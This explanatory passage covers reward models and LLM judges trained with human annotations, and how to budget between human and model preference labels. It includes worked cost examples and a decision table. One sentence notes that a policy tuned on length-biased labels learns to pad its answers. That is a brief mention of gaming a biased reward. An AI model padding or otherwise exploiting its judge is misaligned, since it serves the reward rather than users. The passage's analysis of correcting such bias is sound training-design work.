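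The finished eight-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. Many of these benchmarks test correctness, but the model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes also rose from 64.2% to 77.3%.

Human explanations can also help a judge during reinforcement learning. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,516 annotations of messages written by AI agents. People marked where a message leaked private information or omitted something useful, and explained why. LLM judges that saw the annotations for one message judged a second message for the same task more accurately. On leaks, their agreement with the researchers' own labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The majority vote of the paid annotators scored 0.62. This test covered only 60 messages.

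The annotations mattered more when a small model was the judge. An untrained small model was so inaccurate without them that using it as a reward made policies worse. When shown the annotations, the same model raised the share of messages with neither a leak nor an omission from 19.1% to 32.6% for one four-billion-parameter policy. A reward model trained on the same dataset raised it only to 26.1%. But that reward model had not learned from the omission labels, and its policy omitted more, so the comparison isn't fair. A judge that is shown annotations also needs human annotations for every training prompt, while a trained reward model does not.

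### Choosing how to spend a budget

Liu and colleagues give an example with a $50,000 budget, in which a checked human label costs 50 cents, a guided model label five cents, and an automatic check of an existing label one cent. They suggest buying 50,000 human labels for $25,000 and spending the rest on 500,000 guided labels and several million checks. But the guided labels alone would use up the remaining $25,000. Buying 50,000 human labels, 300,000 guided labels and a million checks would fit the budget.

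They also estimate that 290,000 curated pairs would match the best earlier reward model. The estimate is probably optimistic for a developer starting from nothing, because they drew the pairs from a pool of 16 million that they had already curated with the help of far more human work.

In a smaller case, a developer with $10,000 wants to tune a chatbot on 50,000 pairs. Human labels cost $1 each and model labels one cent. The first $1,000 should go to the final human comparison on 1,000 new prompts, because without it the developer can't tell whether the tuning worked. Another $1,500 buys three human labels on each of 500 random pairs, and $500 buys model labels for all 50,000. The random sample measures the model's accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points and shows how often people agree with each other. The best use of the remaining $7,000 depends on both results.

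| What the random sample shows | Best use of the $7,000 |
|---|---|
| The model agrees with people nearly as often as a perfect proxy could, with no consistent bias | Save it to label the tuned policy's outputs in a later round |
| The model has a consistent bias, such as favouring long answers | Label 7,000 random pairs and apply a statistical correction |
| The mistakes are mostly in one recognisable kind of pair, on which people agree | Have people with suitable tools label those pairs |
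| People disagree with each other | Buy several labels per pair on fewer pairs, and keep the percentages |
| The model is barely better than chance | Discard its labels and train on human ones |

Suppose the model labels 50,000 pairs and gets about 80% right, so that 10,000 labels are wrong. If the developer can find 7,000 pairs on which the model is wrong half the time, having people relabel them would fix 3,500 mistakes and raise accuracy to 87%. Relabelling 7,000 random pairs would fix only 1,400 mistakes and raise it to about 83%. But if most of the remaining mistakes favour long answers, the policy will still learn to pad its answers. Random pairs would then be the better choice, because a statistical correction can use their human labels to offset the bias across all 50,000 pairs. With the best weighting, the 7,000 human labels and 50,000 model labels would estimate a simple average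 as precisely as about 10,200 human labels alone.

If human labels cost $10 each, as they might for specialist work, the developer can't afford the same plan. They could spend $3,000 on a final comparison with 300 prompts, $3,000 on three labels for each of 100 random pairs, and $500 on model labels. The remaining $3,500 would buy only 350 human labels. Replacing model labels with these would fix at most 350 of the 10,000 mistakes. The human labels would be more useful as examples in the judge's prompt, where each one can influence the judge's labels on many similar pairs.
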